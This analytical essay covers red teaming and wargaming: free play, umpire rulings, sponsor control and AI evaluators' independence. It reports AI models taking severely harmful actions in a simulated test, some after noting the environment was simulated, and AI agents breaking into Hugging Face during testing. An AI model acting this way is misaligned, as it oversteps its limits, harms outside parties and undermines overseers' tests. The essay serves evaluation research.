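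The company then built a fixed, simulated version of a misconfigured test and ran several models through it. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, against roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Because the models could still choose what to do but all faced the same situation, the results are better evidence of differences between models than the original incidents are. They are weaker evidence of real behaviour, since the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

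### What free play can find

The US Navy's Fleet Problems were mock battles between parts of the American fleet, held almost every year from 1923 to 1940, and are the subject of Nofi's *To Train the Fleet for War* (2010). The Tides of History's *Book Review* (2020) describes them as the culmination of the navy's annual training and a test bed for its doctrine and tactics. Walker Mills writes in an essay for CIMSEC that the scenarios were genuinely free play, and that the designers often gave Blue too few forces and made it likely to lose.

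By the Second World War, nearly all the navy's senior leaders had taken part in at least one of the exercises. Naval War College staff umpired the exercises, ran wargames and helped plan for war, according to the Hoover Institution. The same people could therefore carry ideas between the wargames and the fleet.

It is harder to say how much this helped to win the war, because historians can't rerun it without the Fleet Problems. Free play also left large gaps, because players can surprise the designers only within the problem that the designers set. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Interwar Naval Experimentation Offers Lessons Today* cites the historian Craig Felker, who argues that the navy concentrated on winning control of the sea in battle, so its leaders missed much of what submarines, amphibious landings and supply would mean in a long war.

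In the 2010s the Pacific Fleet revived the Fleet Problems. CIMSEC's *The Navy's New Fleet Problem Experiments and Stunning Revelations of Military Failure* reported that the fleet's commander, Admiral Scott Swift, admitted his ships had not until recently been practising against other ships in realistic free play. U.S. Naval Institute's *Fleet Problems Offer Opportunities* (2018) describes a planning session about an important tactic that routine exercises had always assumed the fleet could carry out. Someone said, "Sir, you know we can't actually do that." The remark came before anyone put to sea, so free play hadn't directly exposed the problem, but the assumption had gone unchallenged through years of scripted exercises.

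The Marine Corps changed its training for similar reasons. After a trial at Twentynine Palms in spring 2018, the commandant, General Robert Neller, ordered that the regular training exercise end with a five-day free-play battle from autumn 2019. Before the first large battle, his successor, General David Berger, said he was ready to see everyone from lance corporals to commanders fail (Breaking Defense, 2019).

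In the trials before that, troops had already done things that targets on a firing range never do. British Royal Marines hid howitzers by pushing the barrels through the windows of buildings, wheeled them out briefly to fire, and built dummy guns from hardware-store supplies. The Americans never found and destroyed all the howitzers. In another battle, an American battalion saw from the air that the defenders were massed exactly where it planned to enter the city, so it attacked a different district and surprised the defenders.

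Even these battles were partly scripted. In summer 2019 the controllers kept returning the adversary's casualties to the fight because the scenario required it, and partway through they also returned some of the other side's. The casualty totals are therefore a poor guide to losses in a real war.

We have good evidence that the exercises changed what the Marine Corps does. D. J. Furness, commander of the 2nd Marine Division, reported in *MWX 1-20 Summary from CG, 2d MARDIV* (Marine Corps Gazette, 2020) that his division had revised its standing procedures and long-range training plan afterwards. The U.S. Marine Corps now describes a six-day free-play exercise alongside a 31-day course of live-fire training.

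The evidence that marines now fight better is weaker. Furness commanded the division and Hanson worked for the control group, and neither compared units that had done free play with units that hadn't. Hanson saw marines get better at hiding during each exercise. But he also saw much the same mistakes from one exercise to the next, so the lessons may not have spread far beyond the units that learned them.

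### Matching the method to the purpose

Hanson compares scripted drills to a boxer's punching bag and free play to a sparring partner. A boxer needs both, and the Marine Corps teaches the drills before it tests people against an opponent.

Defense Department officials made a broader version of this point to GAO, saying that a "one size fits all" approach would limit what wargames could do and that no single game should justify a major decision. They added that wargames don't predict the future or show how many weapons to buy. Yet the department's guidance says that wargames and experiments together provide an "evidentiary basis for investment decisions". The two positions are compatible if leaders combine many games with other evidence, but the guidance also makes it tempting to treat one persuasive game as proof.

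The officials also described some clear mismatches. Sponsors could get games with a foregone conclusion, and one command suspected an aerospace contractor of using a wargame to promote systems it was selling. GAO gathered these views from a wide range of organisations but didn't check whether each game's method suited its purpose, so its review doesn't show how common such mismatches are. GAO also found a shortage of people qualified to play the enemy, which matters because free play is of little use if the person playing Red doesn't know how the enemy fights.

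Estimating risk is the most demanding purpose because it requires attackers who can look for the easiest route, and enough attempts to see how often they succeed. Organisers can begin with open play to find promising routes, then run repeated trials from the same starting point while still letting the attackers choose their methods. Uplift exercises often aim to estimate risk, and restricting the attackers can then bias the estimate.

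| Purpose | Free play needed | What organisers can reasonably fix | What the result can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Little at first, more once people know the drills | Targets, events and the return of casualties | People have practised the task |
| Demonstration | None | Everything, including the outcome, if they tell the audience | The thing can work under the conditions shown |
| Comparison | Some: players respond freely to the same problem | Starting position, information, time and scoring | One option did better than another on that problem |
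| Discovery | As much as safety and the law allow | The outer boundary | An attack or weakness exists, but not how likely it is |
| Estimating risk | A free choice of methods, over many attempts | The outer boundary, threat profile and scoring | How often attackers of this kind succeed under these conditions |

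## How do umpires' rulings change what an exercise finds?

An attacker can be free to choose any method and still lose because an umpire rules that the attack didn't work. Rulings determine which attacks count as successes and set the situation players face when they make their next decisions. They matter most when a finding depends on a few rulings about something nobody has seen happen, because nobody can check those rulings against experience.

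### From tables to expert umpires

*Kriegsspiel* is German for "wargame", and in English it usually means the Prussian army's games. The younger Reisswitz showed his version to the chief of the general staff in 1824. Officers moved blocks representing troops across a map and gave their orders to an umpire. The umpire used a table and dice to determine what a cannon did to a line of infantry, so the same attack in the same conditions had the same odds whoever was umpiring. People now call this rigid Kriegsspiel.

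Umpiring from tables was slow, and by the 1870s many umpires had dropped them. In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, a Prussian general, argued for free Kriegsspiel, in which an experienced officer decides what happens. Free games could keep pace with real operations and handle moves that no table covered. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, writes that the major powers thought wargaming had helped Prussia win its wars of 1866 and 1870, and that rulings by the director's judgement became more popular as the games spread. But free games depended on the umpire's skill. War Room (2025), the online journal of the US Army War College, quotes a complaint from the time: "there is no one here who understands how to conduct it rightly!"

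Umpires still use both methods, and they have added computer models and structured argument.

| Form | How the umpire reaches a result | Where the organisers' opinions come in |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Looks up the attack in a table, often with a dice roll | When someone writes the table |
| Computer model | Enters the forces and orders into a simulation | When the programmers choose what to simulate |
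| Expert judgement | Decides from experience | At every ruling |
| Structured argument | Hears reasons for and against, then takes a vote or an estimate of the odds | In the choice of who argues and who votes |

Many games combine fixed rules with umpires' judgment. The Naval War College's handbook describes a semi-rigid form, in which the rules produce a result and the lead adjudicator may overrule it, much as the control cell overruled Blue's ship losses in Millennium Challenge 2002.

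A computer model depends on its programmers' assumptions, as with the simulated ships that attacked airliners in Millennium Challenge. It can still look more objective than an expert because it treats everyone alike. Wargamers at the Naval War College, writing in War on the Rocks, say that technology has many benefits but does not necessarily make a game more rigorous.

### One attack under two methods

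Suppose Red, in the invented port game, buys an old freighter, gives it genuine cargo papers and plans to sink it across the harbour channel.

The first umpire uses fixed rules. The rulebook has no entry for blocking a channel, so the umpire uses the nearest one, for an unarmed ship trying to get past patrol craft. It gives a 20 per cent chance of success, so Red needs a 1 or a 2 on a ten-sided die. The umpire rolls a 5, and Blue's patrol craft sink the freighter in the channel. Nobody notices that this is what Red wanted, and the umpire takes the freighter off the map because the rules require umpires to remove sunken ships.

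The second umpire asks for arguments. Red says that patrol crews won't fire on a merchant ship with proper papers, and that if they sink it, the wreck will block the channel anyway. Blue replies that a harbour pilot boards every ship before it enters and that tugs could drag a wreck aside. Five participants then write down Red's chances without conferring and show their answers together: 30, 40, 60, 70 and 80 per cent. The umpire takes the median, 60 per cent, so Red needs a 6 or lower, and the same roll of 5 now closes the port.

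Mouat calls this method estimative probability. He recommends the median for groups of fewer than about twenty people because it limits the effect of one extreme opinion. If the most optimistic person had written 90, Red's chance would still have been 60 per cent. He also records how far apart the answers were, since disagreement among experts may be worth reporting in itself.

The plan, the defenders and the dice were the same in both games, but the sponsor would read in a report on the first that the patrols can handle a hostile merchant ship, and in a report on the second a recommendation to buy salvage tugs.

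The second ruling could still be wrong. Perhaps nobody in the room knew how long it takes to move a wreck, or perhaps Blue's tugs really could do it in an hour. But the argument revealed something missing from the rulebook, which makes ruling by argument better for discovery. Fixed rules are better for comparing two ports, because the umpire would treat both the same way.

### When the umpire becomes a player

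In *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin (2013) argues that the usual methods for adjudicating wargames become unreliable when a problem is new and there is little experience or data, as with information warfare or a regional nuclear war. They also become unreliable when the organisers want to explore a situation instead of teaching officers about one they already understand. One of the two causes he gives is the assumption that adjudicators are impartial controllers, when he thinks they are "dominant players".

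In the freighter example, if the umpire rules that the ship blocks the channel, Blue sends its supply ships to a smaller port up the coast and Red sends raiders after them. Under the opposite ruling, neither side would have gone there. By the fifth day, the course of the game reflects the umpire's opinion about whether a freighter can block the channel as much as either commander's skill. Test data would limit what an umpire could plausibly rule about artillery fire, but a ruling on a new kind of attack may rest only on the umpire's opinion.

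An umpire can change what an exercise finds without favouring either side. Hiding which side made a move would help, and this is possible with scorers in an uplift exercise, but an umpire who keeps the master map can't avoid knowing. Downes-Martin's remedy, as summarised in *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026), is to study adjudicators' behaviour in the same way as players'.

The other cause Downes-Martin gives is that organisers treat the players' decisions as the main product of a game, when the reasons behind them are more useful. Blue's decision to use the smaller port means little if it followed from a doubtful ruling. But if Blue's commander explains that the staff had never thought about needing salvage tugs, that is true however the umpire ruled on the freighter.

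Even so, CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* concludes that discovery games will continue to need human adjudication staff, though the staff should have better tools. Discovery games are meant to produce moves that nobody foresaw, and someone has to rule on them.

Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004), in *Wargame Pathologies*, had already included controllers in a longer list of things that can go wrong. The project began with an essay by Robert Rubel of the Naval War College, who identified five broad types of failure. Downes-Martin expanded the list, and the group eventually settled on 21. They then examined each part of a wargame, from its objectives and models to its audience, for ways it could fail.

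One fault on the list is the "hand wave", in which umpires lose track of their own assumptions and allow events that break the rules of the game. In the port game, an umpire might rule on the second day that tugs need a week to move a wreck, then on the sixth day let the same tugs clear a damaged Blue ship in an afternoon. The remedy is to write down the main assumptions behind each ruling. Weuve and colleagues also warn about people who do more than one job in a game, and about organisers who worry how the audience will react. An umpire who works for the author of the plan is exposed to both problems.

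They admit that they drew much of the list from memories of failed games, and that their approach was not strictly scientific. The list is useful for checking an exercise, but it can't show how often umpires distort results.

Their definition of success is also too generous for a game meant to produce evidence. They define a "healthy" game as one that meets its objectives, and they accept that winning support for a military doctrine could be a workable objective. A game could then be healthy because lenient umpires helped it persuade people, though they acknowledge that a healthy game may have "noxious side effects". Epstein quotes a stricter standard from a later working group that Downes-Martin chaired, under which the opposite of a valid game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker".

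Rubel (2006), in *The Epistemology of War Gaming*, regards wargaming as inherently a method of research, whatever people use it for, so the knowledge it produces has to be valid. This leaves less room for games that merely persuade. His definition of a wargame, like the Ministry of Defence's, centres on the players' decisions, which limits what a ruling can teach. An umpire's ruling that a freighter blocks the channel isn't evidence that a freighter would, because it only applies what someone in the room already believed. But the game can show how Blue's staff respond to a blocked channel, because they choose the response themselves.

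### The Midway game of 1942

The most famous disputed ruling in wargaming comes from the Japanese navy's rehearsal for the Battle of Midway. In June 1942 Japan sent four aircraft carriers to attack the American-held island of Midway and lost all of them. A month earlier, Admiral Yamamoto's senior commanders had spent four days playing through the plan aboard his battleship, according to the Naval War College Museum's *You Sank My Aircraft Carrier!* (2021). Yamamoto's chief of staff, Rear Admiral Ugaki, ran the game and was its chief umpire.

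During play, the American side sent bombers from the island against the Japanese carriers. An umpire rolled dice and awarded nine hits, enough to sink the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. Ugaki cut the hits to three, which saved the *Akagi*. The *Kaga* still sank, but it reappeared in a later game about the next operations, against New Caledonia and Fiji.

People often tell the story more dramatically. A 2002 U.S. Naval Institute article about Millennium Challenge says the umpires cancelled the sinkings to avoid offending their superiors. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-006-1* says the officer playing the Americans did exactly what Admiral Nimitz later did, and that the umpire ruled it "impossible". The museum's account doesn't support this. In it, the bombers fly from the island, whereas Nimitz's carriers waited in ambush and their dive bombers destroyed the Japanese ships.

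No records of the game survive. The museum traces the story of the nine hits to one witness, Fuchida Mitsuo, who commanded the *Akagi*'s air group and published his account in 1951. He wrote that Ugaki "frequently intervened to set aside rulings made by the umpires" and that every operation in the game went off without difficulty. But Fuchida got other things wrong. He said that the Japanese carriers were minutes from launching a strike when the American dive bombers arrived, though official records show that the aircraft were still in their hangars. He also falsely claimed to have been at the Japanese surrender in 1945.

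Jonathan Parshall and Anthony Tully call the game "four days of scripted silliness" in *Shattered Sword* (2005). Their opinion deserves respect, since HistoryNet credits the book with discrediting the story of the strike that was about to launch. But if Fuchida is the only witness to the overruled dice roll, they can't know much more about it than he tells us.

If the account is accurate, Ugaki's decision to cut the hits was defensible. In the real battle, B-17 bombers from Midway dropped dozens of bombs on the Japanese carriers from high altitude and all of them missed, so even three hits was generous. Ugaki couldn't have known that in May, but the museum's curator, Rob Doane, thinks the ruling was sound given how poorly such bombers performed against moving ships.

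Ugaki's reasons for his ruling were worse than the ruling itself. According to the museum, he didn't believe the Americans would be so aggressive, and he was confident the carriers could defend themselves. He was wrong about both. If the umpires had recorded why they changed the result, someone might have asked whether a different kind of American aircraft would have done better.

*More Midway and the Fixed Wargame Hypothesis* (2011), a post on a naval wargaming blog, quotes and disputes a related criticism by the historian Matthew Caffrey. Caffrey says Ugaki never dealt with the question the sinkings should have raised, which was what would happen if the Americans hit first. The blogger replies that, because of the game, the carrier commander was ordered to keep half his torpedo bombers armed for use against ships in case American carriers appeared. So the planners did learn something, but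 those orders were about hitting back and didn't settle whether the plan could survive the loss of two carriers.

The best defence of bringing back the *Kaga*, which a comment below the post credits to Alan Zimm, is that the staff couldn't usefully rehearse the next operations without it. The Marine Corps returns casualties to an exercise for the same reason, and it is a good one if the purpose is practice. If the purpose was to find flaws in the plan, as the museum says it was in theory, the loss of the carrier was the most useful result the game had produced. Japan postponed and then cancelled the later operations after it lost its real carriers. Ugaki could have served both purposes by playing the next operation twice, once with the *Kaga* and once without it.

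### Language models as umpires

A large language model can read a move written in ordinary English and write a ruling in seconds. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models (2024)* introduced Snow Globe, a system for automating games in which players aren't limited to a menu of moves. Umpires have since begun to use language models in games with human players.

In the Army War College pilot that War Room described, students played the two sides in a fictional Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The instructors gave both sides' plans to a language model and asked it where the plans collided and what the outcome should be. They didn't tell it which criteria to use. Its rulings took into account the balance between risk and decisiveness, how well each side combined its different kinds of forces, and how each side dealt with allies. The instructors noticed that these criteria broadly matched their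 curriculum. They decided the results of large battles themselves, corrected the model when it made up facts, and changed some outcomes to give students a particular problem to solve. They called the results "universally positive" but did not compare the model's rulings with those of human umpires working alone.

Other researchers give the model a checklist. For *WARBENCH (2026)*, a test of how language models make military decisions, three experts in military law broke broad legal principles into specific items for an AI judge to mark. The researchers report that the judge did better with these items than without them. *CriticaLLM (2026)* used one language model to run fantasy role-playing games and another to reject moves that broke the rules or didn't fit the story. All nine expert volunteers had at least one move rejected. Most of the rejections were legitimate, but in a wargame the rest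 would have wrongly restricted the attacker.

Epstein measured umpires' consistency directly, using 378 moves from nine games. The games were about the July 2026 incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. For each move, the player had stated its chance of success and given arguments for and against it. A 20-sided die then decided the result. Epstein kept the moves and the dice rolls and changed only the umpire, so any difference in outcome came from the umpire.

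The exercise's rulebook turned the player's stated chance into a target for the die:

target = (100 − stated percentage) ÷ 5 + 1

A stated 60 per cent chance of success gave a target of 9 on a 20-sided die, because 12 of the 20 faces show 9 or higher. The umpire then adjusted the roll according to the arguments and the player's resources. In one case the die showed 10, the roll received a bonus of 2 under the rulebook, and the move succeeded. When Epstein let Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro set its own target for the same move, it chose 12 and added no bonus, so the move failed.

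Epstein tested two AI umpires under two methods. Under the semi-rigid method, the AI started from the rulebook's target and could adjust it, while under the free method it set the target itself. Epstein then ran each umpire again on the same moves. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| AI umpire | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

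Under the free method, replacing Claude with Gemini as umpire changed 17.5 per cent of outcomes, but the table shows that two runs of the same umpire differed almost as much. The swap itself accounted for only about three percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm an effect that small.

The semi-rigid method was consistent, but a player could get an easier target by exaggerating the odds, because the rulebook based the target on the player's own claim. Gemini kept the rulebook's target in 92.9 per cent of its semi-rigid rulings, so its rulings mostly preserved the exaggeration, while Claude kept it in only 16.4 per cent. Under the free method, both relied much less on the players' claims.

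The AI umpires also seemed overconfident. Epstein set up a panel of four AI systems from different developers and let each answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The spread of their estimates also didn't help to identify the moves on which the panel would depart from the rulebook, although Mouat values that spread when people make the estimates. Earlier research found that AI graders tend to favour long answers and their own writing. Epstein's players followed a script, so the experiment couldn't show whether an AI umpire would favour moves written by the same AI.

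The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The number of successful moves rose from 271 under the rulebook to 279 under the panel, so an organiser who checked only the success rate would have missed most of these changes.

Whether such changes matter depends on what the organisers conclude from the game. The original exercise had four published findings. For each one, Epstein counted the rulings it depended on, then checked how often it appeared under the different umpires and in the repeat runs.

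| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games in which it appeared, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| The players adopt a condition on releasing future AI agents | 190 | 8 to 9 |
| The AI lab lets outside investigators in | 76 | 2 to 3 |
| New AI agents resume the earlier agents' work | 15 | 6 to 9 |
| Investigators admit a weakness in their evidence | 11 | 7 to 8 |

Epstein suggests that a finding is safer when it rests on more rulings. This would limit Downes-Martin's argument, since no single ruling would dominate a finding that depends on hundreds of them. The idea is plausible, but four findings are too few to establish it, and the one with 11 rulings moved less than the one with 15. Having many rulings also doesn't help if the umpire makes the same mistake in all of them.

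The study is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and Epstein belongs to the Long Game Project, which built the exercise. The study had no correct answers or human umpires to compare the AI rulings with, so it can't show whether the steadier AI umpires were more accurate or whether human umpires would have been more consistent.

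## What makes a red team independent?

A red team is independent if the people whose plan it tests can't control what it finds. Biased umpires can threaten that independence, but even a sponsor who doesn't interfere with the umpires' rulings can still pick the attackers, write their brief, overrule them during play, read their report first and decide whether to publish it. Different people may hold these powers, so a team can be independent in some ways and not in others.

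### Choosing the team and writing its brief

Suppose the sponsor of the invented port game is the admiral who wrote the harbour's defence plan. He never speaks to the umpires, who are scrupulous, but he chooses six retired bomber pilots to play Red. They try hard to win, but they attack mostly from the air because that is what they know, and none of them thinks of using fishing boats.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) lets the red team's leader choose its members. It recommends four to eight people, a mix of experts on the subject and good analysts who know nothing about it. Letting the leader choose makes the team more independent only if the commander whose plan is being tested doesn't choose the leader.

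Sponsors normally write the brief, because someone has to say what the game is for. In the ministry's terms, they set the "exam question". If the admiral asks whether an air raid could close the harbour, Red has to attack from the air, even if half its members are fishermen who know more about boats than aircraft. The report may correctly conclude that the harbour survived, but readers may forget that the game tested only an air attack.

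A vague brief can also threaten a red team's independence. The Defense Science Board (2003) reviewed red teams for the US defence secretary in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*. Members of its task force said they had rarely received a clear objective when they served on red teams themselves. The board warned that a bureaucracy can "capture" its red team, and that a team can also give up its independence by trying to guess what the sponsor really wants.

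Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, advises a game's director to settle the objectives with the sponsor in person. The director should ask what the sponsor wants, why they want it, why they don't already have it, and when they will leave their post. Asking why they don't already have it can reveal hidden agendas and political pressures. A sponsor's staff once told Downes-Martin their boss's top priority, but when he insisted on meeting the sponsor, the sponsor flatly contradicted them.

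### Changing the game during play

The admiral could also let Red plan its fishing-boat attack and then order the boats to sail in daylight. The umpire would correctly rule that Blue's patrols see them coming. Van Riper gave up command of Red in Millennium Challenge 2002 after the exercise director began bypassing him to give orders like this.

Downes-Martin's "three witches" are the director's superiors, the senior players and the sponsor. He objects to their interference because they are rarely experts in designing games and may have a stake in the answer. He cites three conditions that researchers have found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud, and all three can apply to an important wargame: the culprits thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an experiment exactly.

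Interference can also hurt the sponsor. In one major game, one of the director's superiors and an officer on the sponsor's staff forced a design change halfway through. Analysts could no longer relate events before the change to those after it, and the sponsor lost information the game was supposed to provide.

Downes-Martin wants games to have funding that the sponsor doesn't control, and directors to have superiors who will support them. He also wants the final report to record who ordered any change during play and how it probably affected the results. But if the director's own superiors order a change, he expects the director to make it. The written record is therefore the most dependable safeguard, because readers can still learn about the change from it when the other safeguards have failed. He draws on his own long experience of wargaming, which can't show how often such interference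 happens.

### Reading and publishing the report

When Red finishes its report, the admiral reads the draft. He may correct a mistake about the depth of the channel. He may also ask Red to move the material on the mines to an appendix, or withhold the report until the government has paid for his new patrol craft.

The US Navy has a better arrangement for the team that looks for weaknesses in its ballistic missile submarines. The team reports to a senior official who is outside the submarine programme's management and can order changes. The Defense Science Board thought this helped explain why the red-team programme, which began in the early 1970s, had lasted so long.

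Control over publication can mislead people even when every report is accurate. Suppose the admiral commissions four separate red teams, each with an even chance of closing the port. The chance that at least one of them fails is:

1 − (1/2)⁴ = 15/16

He will therefore nearly always have a reassuring report to publish. Readers can allow for this only if they know how many tests he ordered.

The board also listed leaks among the causes of failure, because a team that takes its findings to outsiders loses the confidence of the people it advises. It recommended "independence with accountability", which includes keeping the work confidential. Confidentiality is sensible when a team's only job is to improve its organisation's decisions, but it is a problem when outsiders have to rely on the result. The public couldn't read even part of Van Riper's report until 2024.

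Joint Forces Command supplied one of the task force's advisers, but the board still judged the command's experiment, Millennium Challenge, "more demonstration than experiment".

Zenko interviewed more than 200 people for his book *Red Team* (2015) and drew six general principles from their experience. Cancian (2017), in *Red Team*, a review of the book, describes them:

- The boss must buy in. A red team does no good if the leaders have already decided or don't intend to listen.
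- Be outside and objective, while inside and aware. The team should escape the organisation's groupthink but understand its concerns.
- Be fearless sceptics with finesse.
- Have a big bag of tricks. In computer security, though, the best teams take care to use simple techniques that a real attacker might use.
- Be willing to hear bad news and act on it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's red team warned of critical security weaknesses before the attacks of 11 September 2001, but its leaders didn't act.
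- Red team just enough, but no more.

Zenko told WBUR (2015) that the theme of his book was "you can't grade your own homework". After a decade of advising organisations, he still describes internal reviews in which advocates manipulate the process and leaders signal the answer they want (*Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, 2025). But his six principles are mainly about getting an organisation to listen, and a red team could follow them all and still leave the public with no way to check its findings.

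### When an independent team misleads

A sponsor may want a plan to fail. The Ministry of Defence warns that unscrupulous people can use red teams to do "hatchet jobs", as an admiral might on a rival's plan. The attackers can also have their own motives, as Van Riper did when he set out to expose ideas he thought dangerous.

Suppose Red discovers that the port game's software treats any sunken vessel as an obstacle, so it sinks 20 rowing boats in the channel. The software closes the harbour, though a real supply ship could get past them with little trouble. A team that wants to embarrass its sponsor has a strong incentive to look for such flaws and little incentive to report them, so someone outside the team needs to check whether its successful attacks would work in reality.

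Isolating a red team from the defenders can also make its work less useful. Some of the red teams that tested American missile defences had little contact with the developers. They described countermeasures an enemy might develop, but according to the Defense Science Board, their work tended to have little effect on the programme. Other teams studied the weaknesses of the actual system, which required a constant exchange of information that was hard to maintain.

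But attackers without inside knowledge can still attack well. In the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, groups of about six young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees had no classified information about the missile defences. They used commercial software and electronics to build countermeasures, several of which worked in flight tests. Their ignorance was part of the threat profile, because the organisers wanted to know what a relatively unsophisticated enemy could do. A team representing a hostile insider would need to know much more.

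The board said organisers can adjust a red team's access. Organisers can give the team more information without giving the sponsor more control over the team's report.

### Who controls an AI red team

When an AI developer's own staff test its models, the company picks the team, writes the brief, can stop the work, reads the results first and decides what to publish. The staff have the best access, but outsiders have the least reason to trust them. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues that current practice concentrates on flaws in individual models and neglects the wider systems around them. It also warns that red teaming can become a performance if nobody acts on the findings. The Ministry of Defence similarly warns that token criticism can make people more confident in a bad plan because the plan appears to have passed a test.

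Paid contractors come from outside the company but may depend on it for business. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, meaning an outside organisation that works inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for this work directly, and Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports a stricter standard, under which evaluators should hold no shares in the developer and take no funding from it.

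Government institutes don't depend on developers for income, but they may depend on them for access. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to their major new models before and after release. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes the institute's plans to give the companies feedback on safety, but doesn't mention a right for the institute to publish its findings.

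Outside researchers can also run short of time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers investigated, two from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and they eventually had six. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Even with complete freedom to publish, they could have missed things that a longer investigation would have found.

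### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company and give them access like an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Later that month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

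Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators:

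| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow questions | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Findings without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions and evaluators can dispute them publicly |
| Third | Nearly everything an employee can | Much the same as the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, so Anthropic has more control over publication in a field where developers use uplift exercises. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after the review.

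Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. METR's final terms are much better, but Anthropic still chose its own evaluator. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing inspectors inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not the way METR was chosen, because bank inspectors answer to the regulator.

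OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see unreleased model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

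OpenAI restricts its assessors more tightly than Anthropic restricts METR. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the individual members of the assessment teams and choose which staff they interview. It can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It also said that METR's work would be narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its criticism needs checking, but other reporting supports the point about interviews. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

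OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners, but concludes that it doesn't give assessors the employee-like access Altman promised. That seems right, since an employee can usually talk to colleagues without first asking the company's permission.

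Staff may also be afraid to talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said his former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to evaluators. METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would let evaluators hear from people afraid to speak openly. Anthropic says it encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks.

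## What other evidence shows that restrictions change what attackers achieve?

Millennium Challenge 2002 was a single event, and many of the warnings about umpires and sponsors come from wargamers' memories of games that went wrong. Other evidence comes from two American programmes that repeatedly sent mock attackers against real defences, and from an experiment that varied the attackers' instructions. Nuclear power plants that strengthened their defences for a test lost to the mock attackers less than half as often as plants that didn't. Some military networks held off cyber red teams playing weak attackers, but important missions were still at risk from teams playing strong ones. In the experiment, attackers' success rates differed by only two to seven percentage points, but the researchers could say more about what caused the difference.

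### Cyber red teams in military exercises

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic testing of American weapons and networks. It also sends cyber red teams into military exercises to attack the networks that commanders rely on. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* covers 45 assessments conducted during exercises in fiscal year 2021.

DOT&E reported that most exercises gave red teams little time for realistic cyberattacks, because five days is barely long enough to check that a force can do its basic job. Commands therefore usually trained in a "relatively benign cyber environment", which could give them false confidence. Kernan had a similar problem with his landing in 2002.

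Some commanders also didn't want realistic attacks. DOT&E examined 13 training exercises in 2015 and blamed the military's cyber weaknesses partly on a continuing reluctance to build realistic threats into training, Federal News Network reported. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered forces in 2011 to demonstrate that they could keep fighting through an advanced cyberattack, but years later DOT&E said such demonstrations had "yet to become routine".

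The red teams still found weaknesses. The same DOT&E report says that assessments during exercises kept turning up vulnerabilities that nobody had detected before. These successes are good evidence of a problem, because a hostile state would have had more time and fewer rules. (They would be weaker evidence if the organisers had also given the red teams help that a real attacker wouldn't get.)

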